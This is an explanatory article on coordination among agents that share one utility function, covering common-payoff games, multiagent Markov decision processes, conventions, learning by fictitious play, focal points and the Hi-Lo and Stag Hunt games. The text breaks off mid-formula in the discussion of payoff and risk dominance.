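# Coordination among agents that share one utility function

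## Why a shared goal does not guarantee coordinated action

A coordination problem arises when several agents want the same outcome, choose their actions separately, and need those actions to fit together. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a robot or a program. The philosopher David Lewis collected everyday cases in his 1969 book *Convention*, including one that Lepore and Stone retell in *David Lewis on Convention*. A phone call drops, and both people want to keep talking. If both redial at once, the connection fails, and if both wait, nothing happens, so exactly one of them has to dial. Even though they share a goal, the call may not resume, because what each should do depends on what the other is about to do.

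### Games with a single payoff

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of some agents, the actions open to each, and the payoff each agent gets from every combination of actions. A combination with one action per agent is a joint action. In a common-payoff game all agents get the same payoff from any given joint action, so a single number per joint action covers everybody's interests. Call the two people Ann and Ben, and give both of them 1 if the call resumes and 0 if it does not:

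| | Ben redials | Ben waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann redials** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ann waits** | 1 | 0 |

A strategy is an agent's rule for choosing an action. It can fix one action or assign probabilities to several ("toss a coin, redial on heads"). A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible given the other agents' strategies. For example, if Ben waits, Ann's best response is to redial. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. The phone game has two obvious equilibria, one where Ann redials and Ben waits and one where they swap roles. Each yields 1, the most the game offers, so both are optimal joint actions.

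A less obvious equilibrium arises if Ann and Ben each toss a fair coin to decide whether to redial or wait. The call then resumes half the time, so this equilibrium is worth half as much as the good ones. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because redialling and waiting each succeed half the time against a partner who tosses a coin. Craig Boutilier makes the same observation about two agents who must both go left or both go right in *Learning Conventions in Multiagent Stochastic Domains using Likelihood Estimates* (1996, online copy dated 2013).

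A team can be in equilibrium and still do badly, but every optimal joint strategy is a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the team is playing an optimal joint strategy and one agent could raise its own payoff by switching strategies alone. Because all agents receive the same payoff, the switch would raise the team's payoff above the optimum, which is impossible.

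The converse fails even without coin tosses. Garrido-Merchán's counterexample has two agents who each pick A or B. With numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| | Second agent picks A | Second agent picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent picks A** | 0 | −5 |
| **First agent picks B** | −5 | 10 |

If both agents pick A, they get 0. If either moves to B alone, they get −5, so (A, A) is an equilibrium even though both would prefer to move together and get 10. Replacing the 10 with a million would not change this, so the gap between an equilibrium and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. The agents have no conflict of interest, but the bad equilibrium holds because moving to B lowers their payoff unless both move at the same time.

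Coordination can fail for a different reason in each game. The A-or-B game has one best joint action, but the team may be stuck on a worse one. In the phone game the team is not stuck, but there are two best joint actions, and the agents must both choose the same one. If Ann has the first in mind and Ben the second, both redial.

### Decisions that unfold over time

Most tasks take more than one step, and the standard model for a team acting step by step is the multiagent Markov decision process (MMDP). Boutilier (1996) proposed it in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* as a general framework for cooperative planning. An MMDP has a set of agents, a set of states (the situations the team can be in) and a set of actions for each agent. The transition probability T(s, a, s′) is the chance that joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. The whole team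 receives one reward, R(s, a), and every agent sees the state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

A policy is a complete plan, which assigns a joint action to every state:

π(s) = (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the team can expect from there on, discounted step by step:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

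A Q-value applies to a state and a joint action together. It is the expected return from taking that joint action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

In each state, an optimal policy picks a joint action with the highest Q-value, where Q-values are calculated assuming optimal play from the next step on.

The dropped call can be modeled as an MMDP in which Ann and Ben try again after every failure, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 when they reconnect. Under an optimal policy the call resumes at once, so the disconnected state has value 1. The two joint actions in which exactly one person dials each have a Q-value of 1, and the two that fail each have a Q-value of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

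That 0.9 is too high if the pair has no way of agreeing, because it assumes that the next attempt will succeed. If they toss coins every time, the value of being disconnected solves V = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9 · V, which comes to about 0.91, and a failed attempt is worth only about 0.82. The gap is small here because each retry reduces the value by only a tenth. In general, as Boutilier points out in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, coordination problems make it hard to judge what a situation is worth, which makes the definition of an optimal policy unclear. The paper's remedy is to include the condition of the agents' coordination mechanism in the state and compute values over these enlarged states. For the phone call, the added information could be whether Ann and Ben have already settled who redials.

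### A team of one mind

An MMDP looks like a problem for a single decision maker whose actions are lists, with one action for each agent. Garrido-Merchán explains that a single controller choosing joint actions can attain the best value of any joint policy, and never needs to randomise to do so. Once someone has computed such a policy, distributing it is trivial, because each agent can see the state, look up the joint action and perform its own component (Amato, 2024, *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

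Boutilier argues that a team can be treated as a single decision maker only if its members agree on which plan to follow. Suppose Ann and Ben each plan for the whole team separately, and both find two optimal joint actions with no reason to prefer either. Copies of the same planning program that break ties in the same way will choose the same action, which may hide the problem, whereas programs written separately may well choose different ones. Garrido-Merchán adds that, in general, no rule lets agents each pick their own part of an optimal joint action without a shared tie-breaking convention or a shared source of random numbers. Treating the team as one agent gives the correct value of the problem but does not specify who does what.

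This is why Boutilier says that Nash equilibria do not solve the coordination problem. The agents can easily list the optimal joint actions, but they have no way to decide which one to adopt. Game theorists already called this problem equilibrium selection. The general problem is harder in one respect. According to *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021), players in an ordinary game may also disagree about which equilibrium they prefer, whereas in the cooperative version they choose among policies that are all optimal for everyone. Agents with a common payoff therefore only need to match their choices.

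Agents can also match their choices one state at a time. Boutilier breaks an MMDP into one-shot games, one for each state, in which the payoffs are the long-term values of the joint actions. If the agents coordinate in every game, their behaviour over the whole process is optimal. Two-by-two games are therefore relevant to long tasks, which can contain many of them, and a team may return to the same game often enough to learn from it.

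### When agents see different things

The MMDP applies only when every agent sees the state, so it does not fit robots in different rooms. The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, keeps the agents, states, actions, transitions and single reward of the MMDP. It adds a set of possible observations for each agent and the probabilities of what the agents observe after each joint action. An agent's policy maps its own history of actions and observations, rather than the state, to its next action, and no agent sees another's history.

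In a small example from Garrido-Merchán, a victim is behind one of two doors, each equally likely. Two rescuers each get a private signal that is right with probability 0.8, then choose a door. They score 10 if both choose the right door and −10 if both choose the wrong one, and they lose points if they split up. Someone who saw both signals could send them to the same door and achieve an average score of 6. Without such a person, the rescuers may do better to ignore their signals. The signals disagree 32 per cent of the time, so if the penalty for splitting up is 20, following them yields −0.4 on average, while always entering the same prearranged door yields 0. If the penalty is only 2, following the signals yields 5.36. The signals are equally accurate in both versions, so whether the rescuers should use them depends on the penalty for splitting up.

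The proof about optimal joint actions also applies to optimal joint policies here, because it relied only on the common payoff. According to Amato, however, finding optimal joint policies for a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, while a problem with one agent that sees the state can be solved in polynomial time.

### Communication, convention and learning

A central controller can avoid the coordination problem by choosing the joint action and telling each agent its part. This is a strong option where it is possible. However, Amato notes that every agent must have fast, free and perfect communication with the controller, and that the number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent. Ten agents with five actions each have 9,765,625 joint actions.

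For agents that do choose separately, Boutilier sorts the solutions into those based on communication, those based on convention and those based on learning.

Agents that communicate can divide up the work or announce what they are about to do, and they need not talk about everything. Probine et al. (2026), in *When Should Agents Coordinate in Differentiable Sequential Decision Problems?*, study motion planning for teams that will settle into some equilibrium, though perhaps not the best one, and ask how the team should communicate to rule out the worse ones. But communication requires a shared code. Lepore and Stone give the example of the lanterns of Paul Revere's ride, where one meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea. The opposite code would have worked equally well if sender and receiver both used it, so choosing a code is also a coordination problem.

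A convention is a rule that tells each agent which of several workable options to take. A designer can impose one from outside, such as the rule of driving on the right, so that the agents need to consider only the joint actions it allows. Lewis gave an example from his youth in Oberlin, where, Lepore and Stone report, the original caller redialled if a call was cut off and the other person waited. The reverse rule would have worked too, and Lewis counts a rule as a convention only if people could have followed another solution. Conventions can also arise without a designer. Bertrand Russell and W. V. Quine both noticed that people could not have founded language by agreement, because they would have needed a language to agree in. On Lewis's account, people facing a new problem do whatever occurs to them, sometimes match, and treat the success as a precedent.

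Learning brings in that kind of history deliberately. The agents play the same game repeatedly and adjust to what happens. Much of the work on this uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent has no model of its problem and improves by trying actions and observing rewards. Q-learning is a widely used method of this type. The agent keeps a table of estimated Q-values, and after taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it corrects one entry:

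Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action a′) and the old one. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. For a single agent that sees the state, the table converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps exploring and gradually lowers α. A team can use the same formula with joint actions in place of single ones.

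Ann and Ben start with a table of zeros and α = 0.5. The entry for "Ann redials, Ben waits" rises to 0.5 after one success and 0.75 after two, and approaches 1 with further successes. The entry for "Ben redials, Ann waits" also approaches 1. By then, Ann and Ben have learned what each arrangement is worth but still have not settled who redials. Amato notes that agents who solve an MMDP separately need some additional coordination to make sure they arrive at the same policy.

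If each agent instead learns only about its own actions, Q-learning's guarantee no longer holds. Garrido-Merchán shows that such an agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the others keep their policies fixed. When all the agents learn at once, their policies keep changing, so the value of redialling changes with the other person's habits. This does the most harm in games where a mismatch carries a large penalty.

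## Two equally good choices: the left-or-right problem

Ann and Ben each go left or right. If they choose the same side, they both get 1, and otherwise they both get 0. Boutilier studied this game in 1996 because it isolates the tie between optimal joint actions, here left-left and right-right.

Suppose both agents toss a fair coin to choose left or right. Two of the four equally likely combinations match, so they succeed half the time. If they keep tossing until they match, the expected number of rounds E satisfies E = 1 + ½E, because they always play one round and half the time have to start again. That gives E = 2.

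The expected wait grows quickly from two rounds as the number of agents or options increases. If n agents each pick one of m options at random, the chance that they all pick a particular option is (1/m)ⁿ. They could match on any of the m options, so the chance of a match is m · (1/m)ⁿ = 1/mⁿ⁻¹, and the expected wait is mⁿ⁻¹ rounds. Two agents with ten options wait 10 rounds on average, ten agents with two options wait 512, and ten agents with ten options wait a billion.

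### Where a team needs to coordinate

In a long task, a choice like this may come up in only a few states. Two robots crossing a building need to agree about a doorway if they reach it together, but not about the empty corridors before it. Because an MMDP splits into one small game per state, with long-term values as payoffs, the team can check each state separately for such choices.

In Boutilier's approach, each agent first works out alone which of its actions are potentially individually optimal, meaning that they form part of at least one optimal joint action. To find them, it solves the MMDP for the whole team, lists the joint actions with the highest Q-value in the current state, and notes which of its own actions appear in the list.

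If every agent has only one potentially optimal action, the agents have no coordination problem. The same is true if only Ann has more than one. Each of her potentially optimal actions is part of some optimal joint action, and the others' actions in it must be their only potentially optimal ones, which they will take anyway. So she can pick any of hers.

Agents can fail to coordinate when at least two of them have more than one potentially optimal action. In left-or-right, Ann and Ben each have two such actions, but only two of the four combinations are optimal. If all four had a utility of 1, Ann and Ben would have the same potentially optimal actions and could each choose either one. A state therefore needs coordination when some combination of potentially optimal actions is not an optimal joint action.

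### The lexicographic convention

A designer who builds the whole team can settle these states in advance. Boutilier describes a convention that orders joint actions roughly as a dictionary orders words, hence the name lexicographic. The designer fixes an order of the agents and an order of each agent's actions, and gives both to everyone. In any state, each agent then goes through the same steps:

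1. List the optimal joint actions.
2. Take the agent at the head of the order and find the earliest of its actions that appears anywhere in the list. Strike out every joint action in which that agent does something else.
3. Do the same for the next agent, using the shortened list, and continue until every agent has had a turn.
4. Perform your own part of the joint action that remains.

If left comes before right and Ann before Ben, both go left. The list of optimal joint actions has to shrink after each agent's choice, as an example with three agents, Ann, Ben and Cat, shows. Suppose the optimal joint actions are (left, right, right), (left, right, left) and (right, left, left). Ann's earliest action is left, which rules out the last entry. Ben goes right in both remaining entries, so he goes right. Cat can do either, so she goes left, and the team plays (left, right, left). If each agent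 had taken the earliest of their own actions in the original list, all three would have gone left, which is not an optimal joint action.

The convention is provably optimal. The list starts with at least one entry, because a finite set of joint actions always has a best one. It never becomes empty, because each agent's action comes from an entry still on it. Once every agent has had a turn, the remaining entries all match on every agent's action, so only one entry is left, and it was on the original list of optimal joint actions. Every agent runs the same steps on the same list, so they all reach the same entry and carry it out. This happens in every state, so the team follows an optimal policy.

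The argument assumes that the agents have several things in common. They need the same names for the actions, or "left before right" will mean different things to them. They also need to tell one another apart. This requirement is easy to miss in the left-or-right problem because both agents end up doing the same thing. But at a doorway where one robot must go and the other wait, two identical robots that each assume they are first in the order will both go. Finally, the agents need the same list of equally good joint actions. If they compute Q-values separately and rounding leaves one with 10 and the other with 9.9999 for the same joint action, one may find a tie where the other does not.

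Rules imposed by a designer are also called social laws, and they can be less restrictive than the lexicographic convention. A law requiring cars to drive on the right rules out half the road but lets drivers choose where to go. Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz, who developed the idea for artificial agents in 1992, wanted laws strict enough to prevent conflicts but loose enough for every agent to reach its goals. They found that computing such laws is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large case.

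The lexicographic rule is also a convention in Lewis's sense, because the reverse order of agents or actions would work equally well if everybody used it. Lewis's full definition also requires that people conform to the rule, expect one another to conform, and each prefer to conform if the others do. All this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Because the order is arbitrary, some researchers refuse to break ties this way when a partner may come from a different designer.

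### Learning a convention by counting

If no designer has specified which option to choose, the agents can learn to coordinate by playing repeatedly. Boutilier began with fictitious play, an old method from game theory. Each agent counts how often the other has taken each action, treats the relative frequencies as probabilities for the other's next action, and plays a best response. If two actions are equally good responses, it picks one at random.

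A Bayesian version of the method starts with beliefs instead of an empty record. Ann's uncertainty about Ben's strategy takes the form of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over strategies that she can store as one positive number per action. The numbers behave like counts. If hers are N(left) and N(right), the probability that Ben goes left is

P(left) = N(left) / (N(left) + N(right))

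and each time she sees Ben act, she adds 1 to the matching number.

Suppose both agents start with counts of (1, 1) for left and right. Each thinks the other is equally likely to go either way, so each picks at random. If both happen to go left, the counts become (2, 1). Each now thinks the other will go left with probability two thirds, so both go left again. Every further match adds to the count for left and makes left an even better response, so both agents keep going left.

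If Ann goes left and Ben goes right, Ann's counts become (1, 2) and Ben's (2, 1). Ann now expects Ben to go right, Ben expects Ann to go left, and they change places. This second mismatch brings both sets of counts to (2, 2), and they can pick at random again. So they can match only in every other round, and Boutilier gives the chance that they are still unmatched when round k begins as 1/2^⌊k/2⌋, where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. On average they take three rounds to match. A pair that tosses coins until it matches and then repeats the winning choice takes only two, because it has a chance to match in every round.

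Random tie-breaking is essential here. If Ann always broke ties by going left and Ben by going right, they would swap sides for ever. Each would see the other go left half the time, so both would expect to match in about half the rounds, but they never would. The method also treats the other agent's strategy as fixed, when that agent is learning too. Boutilier remarked that it is surprising the method works at all. Even so, in cooperative games like this one, with payoffs that are rational numbers, the probability that the agents are coordinated approaches 1 as play goes on if they break ties at random.

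Counting helps more when the group is large. In games where n agents must all choose the same one of n options, Boutilier found that ten agents were almost certain to coordinate by the fourth play, averaged over 30 trials. Blind guessing would take a billion rounds on average. After one round, each agent puts a probability of 2/11 on another agent repeating the option it just chose and 1/11 on each of the remaining options. It multiplies nine of these probabilities to get the chance that all the others choose a given option, so that chance doubles with each agent who chose the option last time. Each agent therefore chooses whichever option was most popular among the others.

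Suppose three of the ten agents picked option 4 and no other option got more than two picks. The other seven all see option 4 in the lead and move to it. Each of the three sees only two others on option 4, which may tie it with another option, so some of them may switch in the next round. Those who switch then see at least seven agents on option 4 and return to it. With more agents and options, an early round is more likely to produce a clear leader like this.

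Unequal payoffs for mismatches slow the learning down. Let a match pay 4, and let a mismatch pay 1 if Ann goes left and Ben right but 0 if they do the reverse. With counts of (1, 1), Ann prefers left and Ben prefers right, so there is no tie to break and they start with a mismatch. If p is the probability that Ben goes right, Ann's expected payoffs are

left: 4(1 − p) + p
right: 4p

which are equal only when p = 4/7. Her counts have to add up to a multiple of seven before they can produce that fraction. Starting from a total of 2, they do so after five rounds of swapping sides, and the same is true of Ben's counts. The pair gets its first random choice in round 6 and another in every seventh round after that, so the average wait for a match is 13 rounds instead of 3.

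Raising the reward for matching makes this worse. If a match pays a, the balance point is a/(2a − 1), so at a payoff of 20 the first chance comes only in round 38. In Boutilier's experiments with such games, averaged over 1,000 trials, results plateau until the counts produce another tie. If the balance point were irrational, no counts could reach it, so the guarantee requires rational payoffs.

### Repeated play without shared names

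The lexicographic convention fails if Ann and Ben have no common names for the options. Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller's *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990) examines how well two players can do in that situation if they play the same matching game repeatedly and see each other's choices. At the start, the players cannot distinguish one option from another, so the best they can do is choose at random. Once their choices match, the history of play gives them a common label for one option, "the option we both chose", and they can stay with it.

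Whether a mismatch helps the players coordinate in the next round depends on the number of options. With two options, it does not help, because they will mismatch again if both stay put or both switch. They can only toss coins again, and they need two rounds on average. With three options, they match in the first round with probability 1/3. If they do not, both can go to the one option neither chose, so they need only 5/3 rounds on average.

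With many options, the players can respond to a mismatch by each tossing a coin every round between the two options already used. With ten options this takes 2.8 rounds on average, compared with 10 if they ignored the history. Neither player needs to know which of them is "player one", and the two-option case can't go any faster because the players are symmetric. In practice, one option may also stand out to both people as a focal point, and they can match without any history.

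### Actions that partners see only through their effects

Fictitious play assumes that Ann sees what Ben chose, but in many settings she sees only where he ended up. Boutilier modelled this by letting each agent's action fail with probability 0.1, which puts that agent on the opposite side from the one chosen. If Ann and Ben choose the same side, they finish together with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If they choose different sides, they finish together with probability 0.18. Both see the final positions but not each other's choices.

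Ann can still learn by applying Bayes' rule to the position she observes. Suppose she goes left, Ben goes right, and both actions work. Seeing Ben on the right, she gives probability 0.9 to his having chosen right, and her counts for him become (1.1, 1.9). Ben's counts for her become (1.9, 1.1). Next time they swap sides, and Ann sees Ben on the left. Because she already thought he was more likely to go right, she now gives probability only 0.84 to his having chosen left, and her counts become (1.94, 2.06).

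In the game with visible actions, the counts were tied again at this point. Here they are slightly uneven, so each agent again has a single best response, and the two responses again do not match. If every action keeps having its most likely outcome, a pair that fails to match in the first round will never match.

A failed action can help Ann and Ben coordinate. If Ann means to go right but ends up on the left with Ben, he takes this as evidence that she chose left, and she already knows that he probably did. Both then lean left and can coordinate from then on. Boutilier tried failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.2 and found that the agents took longer to coordinate when their actions were more reliable. Exactly one of the two actions fails in 32 per cent of rounds when the failure probability is 0.2, but in only about 2 per cent when it is 0.01. The failures act as unintended experiments,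 but they also keep separating the agents after they have agreed on a side. With a failure probability of 0.2, an agreed pair ends up together only 68 per cent of the time.

Letting agents randomise among nearly best responses, and not only among exact ties, also helped slightly in Boutilier's tests. A version of fictitious play adapted to hidden actions did much better. Ann ignores her previous beliefs about Ben and updates her counts from the latest outcome alone, adding 0.9 to the side where she saw him and 0.1 to the other. After she has seen him once on each side, both counts have risen by exactly 1. Ties therefore return every second round, and the agents learn about as quickly as they would if they could see each other's choices.

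Under both methods, a run of bad luck can still push a coordinated pair apart, and the agents must keep updating beliefs and recomputing best responses forever. In Lewis's account of convention, by contrast, people simply follow the convention. Boutilier's remedy is for the agents to rule options out permanently. After each round, every agent calculates how likely each optimal joint action was to produce the observed outcome, and discards any that was less likely to produce it than another. If Ann and Ben both end up on the left, left-left had a 0.81 probability of producing that outcome and right-right had 0.01, so they discard right-right and go left from then on. If they end up on different sides, both joint actions had a 0.09 probability of producing that outcome, so they discard nothing.

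Each agent deliberately leaves its own choice out of this calculation. Even if both meant to go right and both actions failed, they settle on left, which is harmless because left is as good as right. They only need to reach the same conclusion, and they can be sure they will because the calculation uses only what both can see. If each agent used private knowledge of its own action, one might rule out right-right while the other ruled out left-left. Neither would ever reconsider, so they could keep missing each other forever.

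In a three-option game that Boutilier designed to stop ordinary fictitious play from converging quickly, this rule guaranteed coordination after one round, because every possible outcome was stronger evidence for one optimal joint action than for the others. But if two optimal joint actions lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agents cannot tell them apart by observing outcomes and have to keep learning in the ordinary way. The experiments are small, mostly with two agents and two actions, and Boutilier called them suggestive but not conclusive.

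### When trying to coordinate is a risk

In the left-or-right problem, agents that fail to match only miss the reward, and they cannot opt out. Boutilier (1999) removed both features. In the version in Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Ann decides whether to opt in or out. If she opts out, both agents get a guaranteed 6. If she opts in, both choose a or b at the same time and get 10 if they match and −10 if they do not. Either way, the game then starts again.

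As with the dropped call, the usual MMDP calculation assumes the agents will match, so it values opting in at 10, more than the 6 for opting out. But a pair that has not yet settled on a or b matches only half the time, so its immediate expected reward for opting in is 0, which is less than 6. Neither 10 nor 0 is the right value for a pair that can learn, because one success lets them collect 10 in every round that follows.

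To value the choice properly, the agents need to know how they will go about coordinating. Suppose they toss coins until they match and repeat the winning choice ever after. Let δ be the discount from one round to the next. A pair that has already matched is worth C = 10/(1 − δ), and a pair that always opts out gets 6/(1 − δ). A pair that has not matched and keeps trying has the value U given by

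U = ½ · C + ½ · (−10 + δU)

which works out at U = 10δ / ((1 − δ)(2 − δ)). Comparing this with 6/(1 − δ) shows that trying is better exactly when δ is above 0.75. With δ = 0.9 the three values are 100 for a matched pair, 60 for opting out for ever and about 81.8 for trying.

Boutilier's method extends this calculation to any such problem by adding information about the coordination mechanism to the state. Here the mechanism is the coin-toss rule, and the added information is whether the agents have matched yet and, if so, on which action. When the agents choose between a and b, the rule determines the probability of each joint action, and the outcome updates both the state of the world and the added information. When Ann decides whether to opt in, she chooses the option with the higher value.

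Value iteration, a standard way of solving such problems, computes these values backwards. It starts from the value of having one round left, uses that to compute the value of having two, and continues until the numbers stop changing. The table gives the results for δ = 0.9. Each column for an unmatched pair shows the total from making that column's choice now and choosing optimally afterwards.

| Rounds left | Pair already matched | Unmatched, opts out now | Unmatched, opts in now |
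|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 19 | 11.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 27.1 | 16.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 34.4 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 24.6 | 24.8 |
| No limit | 100 | 79.6 | 81.8 |

An unmatched pair should take the safe reward when four or fewer rounds remain and try to coordinate when five or more remain. A matched pair should opt in every time. The world is in the same state in all these cases, so a policy that depends only on that state would treat them all the same way.

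The right choice also depends on which mechanism the agents use. If they use fictitious play instead of coin tosses, a mismatched pair will mismatch again in the following round. After one failure, trying again therefore loses another 10 before the agents get a fresh chance. At δ = 0.9, continuing is worth 54.8, less than the 60 from opting out for ever. The best plan for this pair is to try once and opt out for good if that fails. This plan is worth 72, compared with 81.8 for the coin-tossers, entirely because the two pairs respond differently to a mismatch.

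With the same numbers, if Ann could send Ben one message saying "a" before they start, the pair's expected utility would be 100 from the outset, so coin-tossers should be willing to give up as much as 18.2 in utility to send it. Probine et al., whose robot teams also incur a penalty for communicating, treat coordination as a spectrum from joint planning to each robot choosing what is individually optimal.

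These calculations all assume that the agents know the rewards. Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, point out that agents who don't know the game and each receive noisy payoffs must both identify the game and learn to play it together. Their algorithm eventually reaches an optimal equilibrium with probability 1. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier object that such methods pursue the best equilibrium no matter how much reward they lose on the way, even though discounting makes early losses count most. They propose learners that keep beliefs about both the game and the partner, and value an action for the information it brings as well as for its reward.

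They tested such a learner on the opt-in problem against WoLF-PHC, a general algorithm with no special method for choosing among equilibria. Each action had a 5 per cent chance of having the opposite effect. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the Bayesian pair learned to opt in and match in 18 of 30 runs, and the WoLF-PHC pair in one. With a discount of 0.75, the Bayesian pair did so in 15 runs and the WoLF-PHC pair in 17. Those last counts are a poor guide to performance, because opting in is not always the better choice at that discount. A round takes more than one step, so the discount per round, δ, is below 0.75, and at that level even agents who know the rewards and choose by coin toss do better to opt out.

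They then raised the chance of a reversed action to about 11 per cent. Two agents who agree on a or b now match about 80 per cent of the time, for an average payoff of 6.1, almost the same as the safe 6. The WoLF-PHC pair opted out in every run. The Bayesian pair opted in during 10 runs at the higher discount and 13 at the lower, and it had still learned to match in the runs where it opted out.

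## How people match without talking: focal points and the Hi-Lo game

The learners in the left-or-right problem needed at least one round of play before they could tell two equally good options apart. People often match at the first attempt, because they notice features of the options other than the payoffs. The economist Thomas Schelling collected examples in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the best known of which asks two strangers to meet in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. Schelling told *Region Focus* (2005), a magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without communication. More than half of his respondents chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He called such options focal points because they stand out enough for each person to expect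 the others to choose them.

### Matching questions

Schelling put nine such questions to what he called "an unscientific sample of respondents". *Focal Points* (Janssen, 1997) reports that two-fifths of the people who tried to match on a positive whole number wrote 1, while people who could write any number gave many different answers. Schelling's explanation was that many numbers, such as 3 and 7, are appealing, so none is the obvious favourite, but only one is the smallest.

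Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the idea to a controlled test. One group could answer requests such as "name any flower" however they liked. Each member of the other group had a randomly chosen partner in the room, whose identity they would never learn, and had to try to give the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, reproduces some of the results:

| Question | Top answers when choosing freely | Top answers when trying to match |
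|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35.2%, daffodil 13.6% | rose 66.7%, daisy 13.3% |
| Any year | 1971 8.0%, 1990 6.8% | 1990 61.1%, 2000 11.1% |
| Any colour | blue 38.6%, red 33.0% | red 58.9%, blue 27.8% |
| Any positive number | 7 11.4%, 2 10.2% | 1 40.0%, 7 14.4% |

Mehta and her co-authors measured success by a coordination index, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group give the same answer. Janssen reports an index of 0.80 for naming a car manufacturer and 0.79 for naming a mountain. Random choice scores 0.5 with two options and less with more. When people named a flower, the percentages imply an index of about 0.47 for those trying to match and less than 0.2 for those choosing freely. When people named a year, the figures are about 0.4 and at most 0.06.

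People could arrive at a matching answer in several ways. With primary salience, they say the first thing that comes to mind. With secondary salience, they guess what would come to the other person's mind and say that. With Schelling salience, they look for a rule, such as "take the smallest number", that would lead both people to the same answer if both followed it.

The two groups answered too differently for primary salience to be the whole explanation. The number question is also evidence against secondary salience, because someone who correctly guessed what others write when choosing freely would write 7, but the most common answer among people trying to match was 1. The colour question is weaker evidence. Blue was only slightly more popular than red among people choosing freely, so a small misjudgement could have led people trying to match to choose red.

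In *Focal points in pure coordination games*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) used ten further games to test three hypotheses about which rules people use. The hypotheses predicted the most common answer in all but one of the games where they made a prediction. But players coordinated almost as well in the two games where the hypotheses made no prediction, so people must also use rules the researchers had not listed.

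### The Hi-Lo game

An option can also stand out because it pays more. In the Hi-Lo game, Ann and Ben each choose High or Low:

| | Ben chooses High | Ben chooses Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses High** | 10 | 0 |
| **Ann chooses Low** | 0 | 1 |

Schelling introduced this kind of game, and the economist Michael Bacharach named it in the 1990s. Gold and Colman (2018) report in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games* that virtually everyone chooses High in experiments. It is difficult to explain why a rational player should choose High.

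Let p be the probability that Ann gives to Ben choosing High. She expects 10p from High and 1 − p from Low, so High is better if p is above 1/11. This threshold is low, but Ann cannot conclude from best-response reasoning that p is above it. If she is sure that Ben will choose Low, her best response is Low.

Knowing that Ben is rational does not help Ann either. Suppose she expects him to choose Low because he expects her to choose Low, because she expects him to choose Low, and so on. Each is choosing a best response, and if both choose Low, all their beliefs are correct. Gold and Colman call this a vicious circle. Ann has reason to choose High only if she has reason to expect Ben to choose it, and Ben is in the same position.

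### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who developed a general theory of equilibrium selection in 1988, proposed to break the circle with an extra axiom of rationality. Under this axiom, if one equilibrium is payoff-dominant, meaning that it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does, rational players choose it. The axiom has merit because both players can identify High from the payoffs alone, without knowing each other's habits. If they could talk, they would agree on High, and neither would gain by breaking the agreement.

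The objection is that the axiom simply assumes what needed explaining. Harsanyi and Selten themselves regarded it as a temporary measure. Harsanyi later gave it up because of an argument that Robert Aumann made about a different game, the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Ben's:

| | Ben hunts stag | Ben hunts hare |
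|---|---|---|
| **Ann hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Ann hunts hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is for both to hunt stag. But if Ben promises to hunt stag, Ann learns nothing new about what he will do, because he would make the promise whatever he intended. Even if he means to hunt hare, he wants Ann to hunt stag, since he gets 8 if she does and 7 if she hunts hare.

Aumann's argument does not apply to Hi-Lo. If Ben means to choose Low, he wants Ann to choose Low too, so he has no reason to tell her that he will choose High. The same holds in any two-by-two game with a common payoff and two strict equilibria, where a player who moves alone loses. Harsanyi had less reason to retreat from the axiom in such games, although the complaint that it explains nothing still applies.

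The Stag Hunt also introduces a second criterion, risk dominance. In a two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses, where each player's loss is what they would lose by being the only one to leave. In the Stag Hunt, a player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 7 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so the products are 1 and 49 and hare is risk dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the best response to a partner who chooses by tossing a fair coin. Against that partner, hunting hare gives 7.5 on average and hunting stag gives 4.5.

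The two criteria cannot conflict in a two-by-two game with a common payoff and two strict equilibria. Let the better equilibrium pay h, the worse one l, and the two mismatches m₁ and m₂. A player who leaves either equilibrium alone always lands in one of the mismatches, so the products are

better equilibrium: (h − m₁)(h − m₂)
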